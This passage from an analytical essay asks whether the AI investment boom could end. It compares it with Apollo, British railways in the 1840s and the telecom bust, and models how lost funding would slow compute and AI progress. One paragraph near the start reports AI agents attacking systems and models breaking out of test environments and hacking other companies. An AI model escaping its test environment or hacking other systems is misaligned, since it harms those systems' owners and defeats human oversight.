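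But the funding would then depend on politics again. A project costing $244 billion a year would take roughly a quarter of the non-defense spending that Congress now approves each year, compared with 19% for NASA at Apollo's peak. Lawmakers could put it in the defense budget instead, but they would still have to borrow, raise taxes or cut something else. If high interest rates had caused the slump, borrowing would be expensive for the government too. Support could also fade once the United States appeared to have won, as it did with Apollo.

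Voters may also want the government to slow AI rather than rescue it. In a poll by *Transformer*, reported by Hashim and colleagues at the publication, voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. This general preference doesn't necessarily decide how people vote, particularly if they later have to give up AI services they use every day.

Officials can respond to some public complaints about AI faster than others. State regulators and local councils already have authority over electricity charges and building permits, so anger over electricity bills could delay data centers within months. Officials would find it harder to slow AI in response to job losses, because no agency has clear authority to stop a company from selling software that replaces workers. Congress would have to grant that authority, and many employers would oppose it.

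A serious accident could change federal policy fastest. The attacks by OpenAI's agents did little economic damage and hurt nobody, yet they helped persuade the head of a rival company to call for a slowdown. Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems when she presented the SAFE AI Act. If a future incident disabled hospitals or a power grid, Congress might pass an emergency law within weeks, and lenders might withdraw sooner.

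After a serious accident, a government could limit the AI that companies sell to the public while funding research for its own defense and intelligence agencies. Frontier research might then continue with much less private money and fewer customers, and its budget would again need Congress's approval every year.

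## What earlier privately funded booms add to the comparison

If the source of the money determines how long a technology surge lasts, railways and telephone networks are closer precedents for AI than Apollo. Private investors funded most of them because they expected to earn their money back from customers, and no legislature had to renew the funding each year.

Earlier privately funded booms are also closer in size to the AI surge than Apollo was. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that investment averaged 2.4% of GDP in American railroads between 1865 and 1890, and 0.8% in telecommunications between 1996 and 2003. He projects an average of 2.8% for AI between 2025 and 2032. Apollo spending was 0.4% of GDP in its peak year.

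Such booms tend to end when companies have built more capacity than customers want at the going price. The equipment costs a lot to build but little to run, so owners would rather sell cheaply than leave it idle. *Crisis and Mythology in the Telecom World*, a set of slides by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, gives the example of a transatlantic cable that 360networks built for $850 million and that cost about $10 million a year to operate. If the company had borrowed the full cost at 8%, it would have owed $68 million a year in interest. But once the cable was built, it was worth running for any revenue above $10 million a year, so competition could push prices far below the level needed to cover the interest.

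The weakest companies then miss debt payments. Lenders can't easily tell which will default next, so they turn away sounder borrowers too, including some that had counted on new loans to repay old ones.

### The British railway boom of the 1840s

Almost all the money for British railways came from private individuals. Companies needed Parliament's approval because only Parliament could force landowners to sell, so its approvals show how much promoters planned to build. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), Parliament authorized 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Many skeptics had called unsuccessfully for a halt after the 1845 session. Approvals then fell to 1,354 miles in 1847 and to 8 in 1850.

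Actual investment peaked a year after the approvals.

| Year | Railway investment, £ million | Share of GDP | Miles in service | Revenue per mile, £ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 1,833 |
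| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 1,918 |
| 1851 | 9.9 | 1.8% | 6,890 | 2,090 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 1.7% | 7,336 | 2,045 |

In 1847 railway investors spent more than twice as much as Britain spent on its military. Enthusiasm had faded by then, but shareholders had promised much of the money earlier, since they usually paid for their shares in installments as construction went on. Companies also preferred finishing a half-built line and earning a little from it to abandoning it. Investment in 1850 was still higher than in any year before 1845, although share prices had been falling for years.

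Investment fell for five years, to 78% below its peak, and then stayed between £9 million and £13 million a year until 1860. Many of the planned lines were never built. Parliament authorized about 9,400 miles between 1844 and 1847, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852.

The new lines attracted less traffic than the old ones. Between 1845 and 1850, the capital invested in railways grew 2.8-fold, while their revenue grew 2.1-fold. If nothing else changed, this gives a b of about 0.7 in the formula used earlier for AI revenue, the same as in the AI example. The match is a coincidence, and some of the capital was still in unfinished lines in 1850, but the railways show how quickly returns can fall when an industry expands this fast.

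The companies had raised most of their money from shareholders, so the losses showed up mainly in dividends and share prices. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her shares in the York and North Midland Railway, originally £50 each, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20. They had paid 10% a year for some time, but she doubted she would get any dividend for that half-year.

Odlyzko argues that investors could have avoided this, because reliable figures available at the time showed there wouldn't be enough demand. That may be a little harsh. Revenue per mile was rising until 1845, so anyone who looked only at the existing lines had some reason for optimism. The mistake was to expect the same from thousands of miles of new track.

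### American telecommunications, 1996–2003

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the American boom to changes in technology and regulation, which made forecasts of the industry's future very uncertain and, in the end, very inaccurate. The table combines capex figures from *Latest Data Show Broadband Investment Surged in 2013* (Brogan, 2014), a brief from the trade association USTelecom, with Odlyzko's estimates of traffic on the main American internet routes. Total capex covers telephone, wireless and cable companies, and the fixed-line column includes long-distance fiber.

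| Year | Total capex, $ billion | Fixed-line capex, $ billion | Internet traffic in December, terabytes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55 | 39 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 65 | 45 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 72 | 51 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 92 | 66 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 118 | 79 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 111 | 68 | 40,000–70,000 |
| 2002 | 72 | 34 | 80,000–140,000 |
| 2003 | 57 | 27 | 140,000–250,000 |

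Internet traffic grew about sevenfold between 2000 and 2003 while capital spending fell by half. Demand for the internet never collapsed, but companies had built for much faster growth. Traffic was doubling about once a year, yet in September 2000 an executive at the network company UUNET was still saying that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would have been a millionfold increase.

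Builders also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997, according to Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, the internet took up only 10% of American long-distance capacity, and its use was doubling every year. Voice calls took up 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and private data lines took up the other 45% and were growing by 40%. Over four years, these rates give:

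demand growth = 0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 0.7 + 1.7 = 4.0

Demand therefore grew about fourfold by the end of 2001. Over the same period, companies increased the length of fiber fivefold, and better equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much data, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. Companies hadn't bought enough of the new equipment to use all of that capacity, but anyone who needed more could add it cheaply without laying another cable.

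*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) dates the crash to 2000, when investors realized how far capacity exceeded traffic. Prices kept falling afterward. Odlyzko put the monthly price of carrying a megabit per second across the main networks at about $150 in December 2002 and about $100 roughly a year later.

Debt made the bust worse. In 2002, issuers in the United States and Canada defaulted on a record $96.9 billion of high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is riskier, according to *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* (Altman and Bana, 2003). Telecom and other communications companies accounted for about $50 billion of this, more than half. Their bondholders recovered, on average, about 17 cents on the dollar.

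WorldCom's default was the largest. Its bonds had a solid rating until May 2002, and within two months of losing it, WorldCom defaulted on about $30 billion (CFO reports a lower figure from Moody's, over $23 billion). WorldCom had falsified its earnings, but Altman and Bana believe it went bankrupt because it lost its credibility and could no longer refinance its debts. By the end of the year, Odlyzko described capital markets as "closed to telecom". High-yield bond sales across all industries fell by only about a quarter in 2002, so lenders had turned against telecom in particular.

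American telecom companies lost few customers in 2002. Their revenue fell by 2.7%, while their capital spending fell by 35%. Companies can use revenue to buy new equipment, but they have little reason to do so when they already own too much.

Capex has never returned to its 2000 peak, even in nominal dollars. USTelecom's *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) gives $102.4 billion for 2022, the highest figure since the bust. Its *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) gives $89.6 billion for 2024, 24% below the peak.

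### How sharply private investors cut spending

Both industries cut their spending much faster than Congress cut NASA's.

| Spending | Peak year | Change three years after the peak | Largest fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA appropriations | 1965 | −13% | −13% |
| British railway investment | 1847 | −70% | −47% |
| American telecom capex | 2000 | −52% | −35% |
| Fixed-line part of telecom capex | 2000 | −66% | −50% |

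The comparison makes public funding look slightly steadier than it was, because NASA had other programs besides Apollo and the wartime radar laboratory closed within five months of Japan's surrender. But it is hard to argue from these cases that private money is steadier. The yearly approvals that made NASA's budget hard to increase also slowed its decline, whereas thousands of railway shareholders could lose confidence in the same month and needed no one's approval to stop investing.

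Long commitments delayed the fall in railway investment but didn't prevent it. Approvals of new lines dropped by 70% in 1847, the year spending peaked. For AI, new leases and chip orders are probably a better early warning than capex, which partly reflects decisions made a year or two earlier.

Private spending also settled at a higher level than Apollo's did. Railway investment in 1852 was about twice its 1844 level, and telecom capex in 2003 was slightly higher than in 1996. Passengers and callers still needed the service, so companies kept repairing and extending their networks, whereas NASA asked for nothing for Apollo in fiscal 1974. If the five hyperscalers cut spending from the $755 billion forecast for 2026 by the same percentage as telecom companies did over three years, they would still spend about $365 billion, a little less than in 2025.

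### What happened to the tracks and cables

Britain's railways kept running through the bust that followed the 1840s boom, and the network grew every year. By 1856 revenue per mile had passed its 1845 level. Between 1850 and 1900 traffic and revenue both grew tenfold, while the length of track only tripled. Odlyzko calls the boom an investment disaster that nevertheless gave the country a very useful national network.

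Most of the railway companies kept their lines or merged with neighbors, so the track generally didn't pass to outsiders. Ownership changed through the stock market. People who bought shares near the bottom in 1849 later saw prices recover, and the early shareholders had in effect paid for part of the railways these buyers owned.

In telecom, new owners often took over the equipment directly. 360networks' $850 million cable sold for $18 million. To cover running costs and earn a 10% return on that price, a buyer needed about $12 million a year from customers, whereas the original investors would have needed $95 million. The new owner could therefore run a reasonable business on revenue that would have been far too low for the builders.

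eWeek's *Level 3 Goes Under the Sea* describes an even stranger sale. Level 3, a network operator based in Colorado, had sold transatlantic fibers to Viatel for $94 million. About a year later it bought them back for $100,000 and took on $9 million of debt, which Viatel owed to Level 3 anyway.

Level 3 nearly failed too, but investors including Warren Buffett put in $500 million in 2002 (Lincoln Daily News). The company bought WilTel's national network in 2005 and several regional networks in 2006 (InternetNews), and agreed to buy Global Crossing for $3 billion in 2011 (Fortune).

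Companies took years to put the surplus fiber to use. Material hosted by Columbia University cites estimates that they had "lit", or connected to working equipment, as little as 3% of their fibers. Techdirt's *Expensive Dark Fiber Becoming Cheap Lit Fiber* reported in April 2006 that operators were lighting more of them and that the glut was starting to shrink. Some fiber may never have been used, and news reports of bargains covered only the networks somebody wanted.

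Cheap networks benefited internet companies and their users but didn't fund the next generation of technology. Noam (2006) writes that equipment manufacturing collapsed and telecom research withered during the bust. Existing equipment can therefore remain heavily used while progress slows.

### Where AI differs from these booms

Owners of surplus fiber could wait for customers. A strand laid in 2000 was still useful in 2006, and better equipment at each end had made it more valuable. An AI chip left unused for six years may be worth almost nothing, so a new owner of surplus chips would have to find customers at once.

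That might not be difficult if the price were low enough. Electricity is a small cost compared with the chips, so someone who bought the equipment for a tenth of its original price could rent it out cheaply and still make money, much like the buyer of the transatlantic cable.

The short lives of AI chips would also help the industry recover from a bust. Capital spending on American fixed-line networks was still only $28 billion in 2013, a decade after the telecom bust, probably in part because the fiber from the boom was still in the ground. If companies stopped buying AI chips, the surplus would largely disappear within a few years, and they would then have to start buying again just to serve existing customers.

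A more encouraging difference for investors is that AI capacity is sold out. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks shortages of capital, power and equipment now limit AI computing more than demand does. Telecom companies, by contrast, had laid far more fiber than they had connected. But the railways were also busy before their bust, and their revenue per mile peaked in 1845, just before Parliament approved the largest batch of new lines.

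The strongest reason to expect a milder ending is that the largest AI spenders can repay their debts with income from older businesses. In the earlier booms, households put their savings into British railways, and many telecom companies depended on lenders. A wave of defaults like that of 2002 is therefore much less likely among the largest AI spenders.

Funding by profitable companies makes a financial crisis less likely, but it does less to prevent a fall in investment, because the companies can still choose to stop. If Alphabet's managers decided that more chips would earn too little, income from search would protect its bondholders but give the managers no reason to keep buying.

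### Testing for an AI bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of an asset's price that its expected future income can't justify. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) review several ways to detect bubbles and propose using them together. They don't treat AI as a single market, because a chip maker with large profits and a startup with few customers could be in very different positions.

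| Method | Sign of a bubble | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Price far above a model's estimate of future income | The estimate depends on guesses about distant profits |
| Explosive-growth tests | Prices rise faster the higher they get | Real income may be growing explosively too |
| Price-pattern models | Faster-than-exponential growth with ever quicker swings | Results are sensitive to the period and settings chosen |
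| Hype and share sales | Attention and fundraising grow faster than earnings | Attention can reflect real news |
| Payback | Income doesn't cover the cost of equipment | Nobody knows how long the equipment will stay useful |

Valuation seems the most natural method for identifying a bubble, but it depends on long-run profit margins that nobody can observe yet, and a small change in the assumed margin can reverse the result. Suppose a model assumes that a developer will eventually keep 20% of its revenue as profit and values its shares at $200, while the market price is $300. The shares look 50% too expensive. If the long-run margin is 30%, the same model values them at roughly $300, and the apparent bubble disappears.

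The explosive-growth tests, known as SADF and GSADF, avoid such guesses by looking only at how a price or valuation ratio moves. They estimate:

change in the ratio = α + β × previous ratio + adjustments for recent changes

If β is clearly above zero, the ratio tends to rise faster as it gets higher. With β at 0.05 and α at zero, for example, a price-to-sales ratio of 10 tends to rise by 0.5 in the next month and a ratio of 20 by 1. The tests estimate β over many periods to find when the explosive behavior began and ended. They work less well on prices alone. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, so a share price that only kept up with revenue would have looked explosive.

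LPPL models also use price patterns to estimate the date when a crash is most likely. A newer version adds measures of hype and sentiment taken from text. Both can fit patterns in past data that look convincing but don't hold up later.

The payback method is closest to the question of whether spending can last. In Wang and Chen's simplified version, AI investment pays if:

yearly AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ years of life + running costs + required return × invested capital

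Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that costs $10 billion a year to run, and its investors want a 10% return. If the equipment lasts five years, the company needs revenue of $40 billion a year: $20 billion to recover the purchase price, $10 billion for running costs and $10 billion for the return. If it lasts three years, the company needs about $53 billion a year. Annual revenue of $45 billion would therefore be enough if the equipment lasts five years, but not if it lasts three.

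Wang and Chen conclude that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in highly valued private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects, and the least in large infrastructure companies with strong revenue. This is a sensible reading of the evidence up to May 2026, but it is a judgment, since Wang and Chen describe how to run the statistical tests and present no new estimates.

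The term "localized" may also be too reassuring. Nvidia's revenue is real, but part of it depends on spending by developers and data center builders whose own valuations may be too high. Telecom equipment makers also had real revenue in 2000, and their sales collapsed when their customers ran out of money. Wang and Chen recognize this problem and propose testing how much of the demand for AI equipment depends on continued investment elsewhere in the industry.

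Even a reliable test wouldn't tell investors when a boom will end. Wang and Chen cite research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found that sharp price rises in an industry make a crash more likely but don't necessarily mean low average returns, because some industries keep rising while others crash.

Britain had already had a smaller railway boom in the 1830s. Share prices collapsed in 1837, and investment fell from £11 million in 1839 to £4.8 million in 1843. Many of the lines succeeded, even though the boom would probably have counted as a bubble in a test based on share prices. A few years later, investors decided the crash had come too soon. Odlyzko argues that this experience misled them in the 1840s, when they ignored similar warnings and lost their money.

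## What a loss of funding would do to AI progress

British railway investment fell by 70% in the three years after 1847, yet the network kept growing because each new line added to those already open. If AI lost much of its funding, working compute could likewise keep rising for some time, because developers keep using older chips for as long as they work. But AI chips become obsolete much sooner than railway track, and past AI progress came from compute that grew several-fold every year.

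### Yearly spending and working compute

Wachter and Wachter's capex figures for the five hyperscalers, which are forecasts for 2026 and 2027, allow a rough calculation. Suppose that each year's purchases stay in use for five years, counting the year of purchase, and then retire all at once. The working stock at the end of 2026 is the sum of the purchases from 2022 to 2026:

155 + 150 + 226 + 381 + 755 = $1,667 billion

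In 2027 the purchases of 2022 retire and new ones worth $1,090 billion arrive:

1,667 − 155 + 1,090 = $2,602 billion

The stock therefore grows by 56% in 2027. The table shows what happens next if companies keep spending $1,090 billion a year, or if a sudden stop halves that to $545 billion.

| Year | Stock if spending halves, $ billion | Growth | Stock if spending stays flat, $ billion | Growth |
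|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2,602 | 56% | 2,602 | 56% |
| 2028 | 2,997 | 15% | 3,542 | 36% |
| 2029 | 3,316 | 11% | 4,406 | 24% |
| 2030 | 3,480 | 5% | 5,115 | 16% |
| 2031 | 3,270 | −6% | 5,450 | 7% |
| 2032 | 2,725 | −17% | 5,450 | 0% |

If spending fell by half, to $545 billion a year, the stock of equipment would still grow for three more years, because the equipment retiring in those years cost less than that per year. The stock would shrink only once the large purchases of 2026 and 2027 began to retire. If the companies bought nothing in 2028, they would lose only 6% of their stock that year. A funding crisis would therefore leave most of the capacity for running existing models in place.

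Growth in compute, however, drops as soon as funding falls. It also slows gradually if spending stays at its record level.

Some investors already expect a near-plateau in spending. Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said in November that data center spending through 2030 might total $3–4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion previously projected (Thoelcke 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). In the example, the five firms spend $4.4 trillion from 2027 to 2030 if spending stays flat and $2.7 trillion if it halves. Link's forecast falls between these two totals, though it may not cover the same companies.

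The capex figures in this calculation include warehouses and other non-AI spending, which makes the older part of the stock look too large. The calculation also doesn't account for buildings outlasting chips, which lets a company put new chips in an old data center. That would cost about a third less than building a new one, based on Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for a 200-megawatt campus.

The largest omission is that newer chips do more per dollar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement at about 30% a year, less than the 49% a year measured since 2023. If chips improve by 30% a year, computing capacity roughly doubles in 2027. If spending then halves, capacity still grows by 32% in 2028 and 17% in 2032. If spending stays flat instead, capacity grows by 67% in 2028 and 30% in 2032. Capacity doesn't shrink in either case, but both would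 be sharp slowdowns, since the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Five years is a compromise between very different estimates. *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (Sayers, 2026) estimates that data center GPUs, the main type of AI chip, last only one to three years because they run constantly, get very hot and rarely receive maintenance. Alphabet assumes six years for servers in its accounts. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has a financial interest in selling GPUs, says they last eight years or more, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026).

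Records of actual replacements favor the longer estimates of chip life. On Delta, an academic supercomputer, technicians replaced only six of 1,056 chips during the periods studied. The yearly replacement rates were 0.36% for the older A100 chips and 0.82% for the H100s. People who expect shorter lives often cite interruptions to Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs and memory stopped the work 220 times in 54 days, which is about nine stoppages a year for every 100 chips. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that engineers can clear most memory errors with a restart.

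If 0.82% of H100 chips failed every year, about 96% would still work after five years. But that rate comes from only 146 days of use, which is too short to show how the chips wear as they age. Oak Ridge has a longer and more convincing record. It ran 27,756 older V100 chips at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and only 0.4% had one particular kind of serious memory error.

Owners therefore retire most chips for economic reasons. They stop using a working chip when its rental income no longer covers power and space, or when a newer chip would earn more from the same electricity. A shortage now keeps old chips profitable. Thoelcke reports that prices for Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper chips, which first appeared in 2020 and 2022, rose by 30–50% in one quarter at CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI compute. CoreWeave has also signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to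 Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

These prices reflect a boom and would probably fall if developers lost their funding. Owners would still have good reason to keep old chips running, because fewer new chips would be competing with them. A bust could therefore make chips last longer but earn less, which would help anyone who needs compute but not the lenders. Zeoli also argues that a GPU earns more of its income in its early years than the hyperscalers' depreciation schedules imply, so a slump soon after purchase would do the most financial damage.

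In the scenario with halved spending, the stock starts to shrink in 2029 if equipment lasts three years, in 2031 if it lasts five and in 2034 if it lasts eight. Equipment lifetime matters less for AI progress than for investors, because old chips contribute little computing power. In the version with improving chips, equipment bought in 2023 and 2024 makes up 14% of the 2027 stock by cost but only 8% of its capacity.

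### The ceiling on growth

Spending can't keep doubling even if investors never lose confidence. The five firms' capital spending is due to reach 3.4% of US GDP in 2027. If it then doubled every year and GDP didn't grow, it would reach 27% of GDP in 2030 and 54% in 2031. Wachter and Wachter expect it to equal 19% of all American private investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets in 2027, so three more doublings would bring it to about one and a half times that year's total.

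The companies also build abroad, so world output is arguably a fairer measure, but spending growth would still reach a limit, only later. Epoch AI estimates total AI capex in 2026 at almost 1% of world output, and five doublings would bring that to nearly a third.

The same arithmetic applies to a government. In the Second World War, the United States devoted more than a third of its GDP to the military. If AI spending doubled every year from 3.4% of GDP, it could double only three more times before exceeding that share. The limit could rise if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. Epoch AI considers such growth necessary for compute to keep growing fourfold a year once the leading developers use most of the world's supply.

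Those developers still have some room to increase their share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers used less than half. If the top two started at 20% and their share grew by a third each year, it would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. A slowdown in the growth of total compute might therefore take several years to fully affect frontier developers.

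Construction time could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how the time between planning a new AI model and releasing it depends on how much compute the developer needs to add.

| What the developer has to obtain | Investment in compute | Estimated wait, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
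| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they can't know what it would earn. They would rather fund a tenfold expansion, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide whether to fund another. If each tenfold step adds a year to the wait, as the analysis estimates, a developer that might have had $1 trillion of compute around 2030 would have it around 2035.

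So far this constraint has had little visible effect. The analysis assumed that OpenAI's compute stock was growing 2.2-fold a year, but the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned earlier that the previous decade's growth in computing was almost certain to slow. But training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so I trust the calculation that there is a ceiling more than any estimate of when growth will reach it.

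### How much slower compute growth would delay progress

Whitfill and colleagues give the most direct estimate of how slower compute growth would affect AI progress. In their model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. To find the ratio between the two, they estimated OpenAI's yearly spending on research and training compute since 2018, partly from its tax filings, and converted that spending into numbers of calculations. They extended OpenAI's own compute projections beyond 2030 at the final year's growth rate.

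| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing gains from compute | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth has slowed. The last row accounts for the slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen results. This adjustment more than triples the delay but is based on only two model families, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

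The same method gives rough estimates for the two spending scenarios. In OpenAI's data, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the ratio is close to 1. If spending halved and chips improved by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 30% a year from 2028 to 2030. The time horizon would then double about every two years and eight months, instead of every seven months. With flat spending, it would double about every 16 months at first and every two years by 2030. A developer that kept increasing its share of the world's compute would slow down less.

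All of this leaves out automated research. A model that includes it gives a shorter delay, although for a different kind of restriction. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a developer's compute that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share starts at 64%, and they estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

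A cap of 15% would cut such a developer's capabilities research by about three-quarters, but the delay would be only a year because the developer would keep its customers and its total compute could keep growing. A loss of funding could cut research just as deeply and also stop that growth, in which case the delay would probably be longer.

The effect also depends on how long the loss of funding lasts. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining sets progress back by only two or three days, which suggests that a short market panic would do little harm as long as developers could continue their other research. Several years without growth in compute would be much harder to make up.

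### Progress from better algorithms

Better algorithms let developers get more from the chips they have, but estimates of how much more vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance fell roughly two- to sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

The table shows why the disagreement matters. It covers the extreme case, in which training compute has been growing fivefold a year and then stops growing. It measures progress by effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

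| Yearly gain from algorithms | Pace that remains if the gain continues | Pace that remains if half the gain depended on growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 30% | 15% |
| 3-fold | 41% | 20% |
| 6-fold | 53% | 26% |
| 60-fold | 72% | 36% |

If algorithms improve threefold, for example, they supply 41% of the combined growth from algorithms and compute (log 3 ÷ log 15). That 41% would remain if compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace.

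The last column may be closer to the truth, since some algorithms help mostly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, also on a logarithmic scale, to two such changes. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Without growing compute, developers would have gained much less from either.

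If 88% of a threefold yearly gain disappeared when compute stopped growing, about 5% of the original pace would remain. That is probably too pessimistic, because the 88% is partly an extrapolation and covers only pretraining. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, such as reinforcement learning.

### Moving compute to research

Developers could also protect research by giving it a larger share of their compute, but the gain for a single developer is limited. Anthropic already spent about 80% of its compute budget on future models in the first half of 2026. If it had stopped serving customers and given research the rest, research compute would have risen by only about 25%, which is less than three months' growth for a developer whose compute triples every year.

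It would also have given up all the revenue from Claude. A developer short of money would more likely cut research, so a loss of funding could reduce research compute even while the world's stock of chips was growing.

A developer can move research compute from experiments to training. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times suggested that this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in total compute slowed. The largest models would keep improving for a while, but researchers would run fewer experiments and so find fewer new methods for later models.

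Compute can move between companies too. In 2026 xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, rented its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the data center has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, compared with the 600,000 to 700,000 that xAI had in total at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had a little over a million at the time, so the deal could increase its compute by more than a quarter.

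In a bust, weaker developers would fail, leaving more computing capacity for others to rent. If rents fell by half, a developer with the same budget could rent twice as much compute, so the best models could keep improving even as the industry shrank. But Anthropic has already promised to pay for much of its future capacity, so falling rents would help it less than they would help a competitor with cash and few long contracts. Alphabet and Meta might benefit most, since they own most of the compute they use and could give more of it to their own AI developers.

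### Lost staff and halted chip factories

Developers would probably lose staff as well as chips in a funding crisis. Whitfill and colleagues tested the effect of this in a version of their model that includes human researchers. If staff kept growing about 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Hiring therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of progress in this version, and freezing hiring as well would bring the slowdown to about 55%.

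The calculation treats all employees alike, which probably understates the damage from layoffs. Few people have managed the largest training runs, and a developer that lost them might take years to rebuild the team, as Weinberger feared would happen at NASA. But anyone who moved to a surviving developer would still be working on AI, so the industry would lose less than the company they left.

Damage to chip makers could last longest. The 30% yearly improvement in chips depends on research that companies such as Nvidia fund largely from sales. If orders collapsed and these companies cut research, chips could improve more slowly just when AI developers most needed the gains. If spending stayed flat and chips improved by only 15% a year, computing capacity would eventually grow by 15% a year.

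Canceled chip plants are also slow to replace. Epoch AI estimates that a new plant takes four to five years to reach full production. If chip makers canceled a plant in 2028 and demand returned in 2030, a replacement begun that year would not be in full production until 2034 or 2035. Upgrading an existing plant would take about two years.
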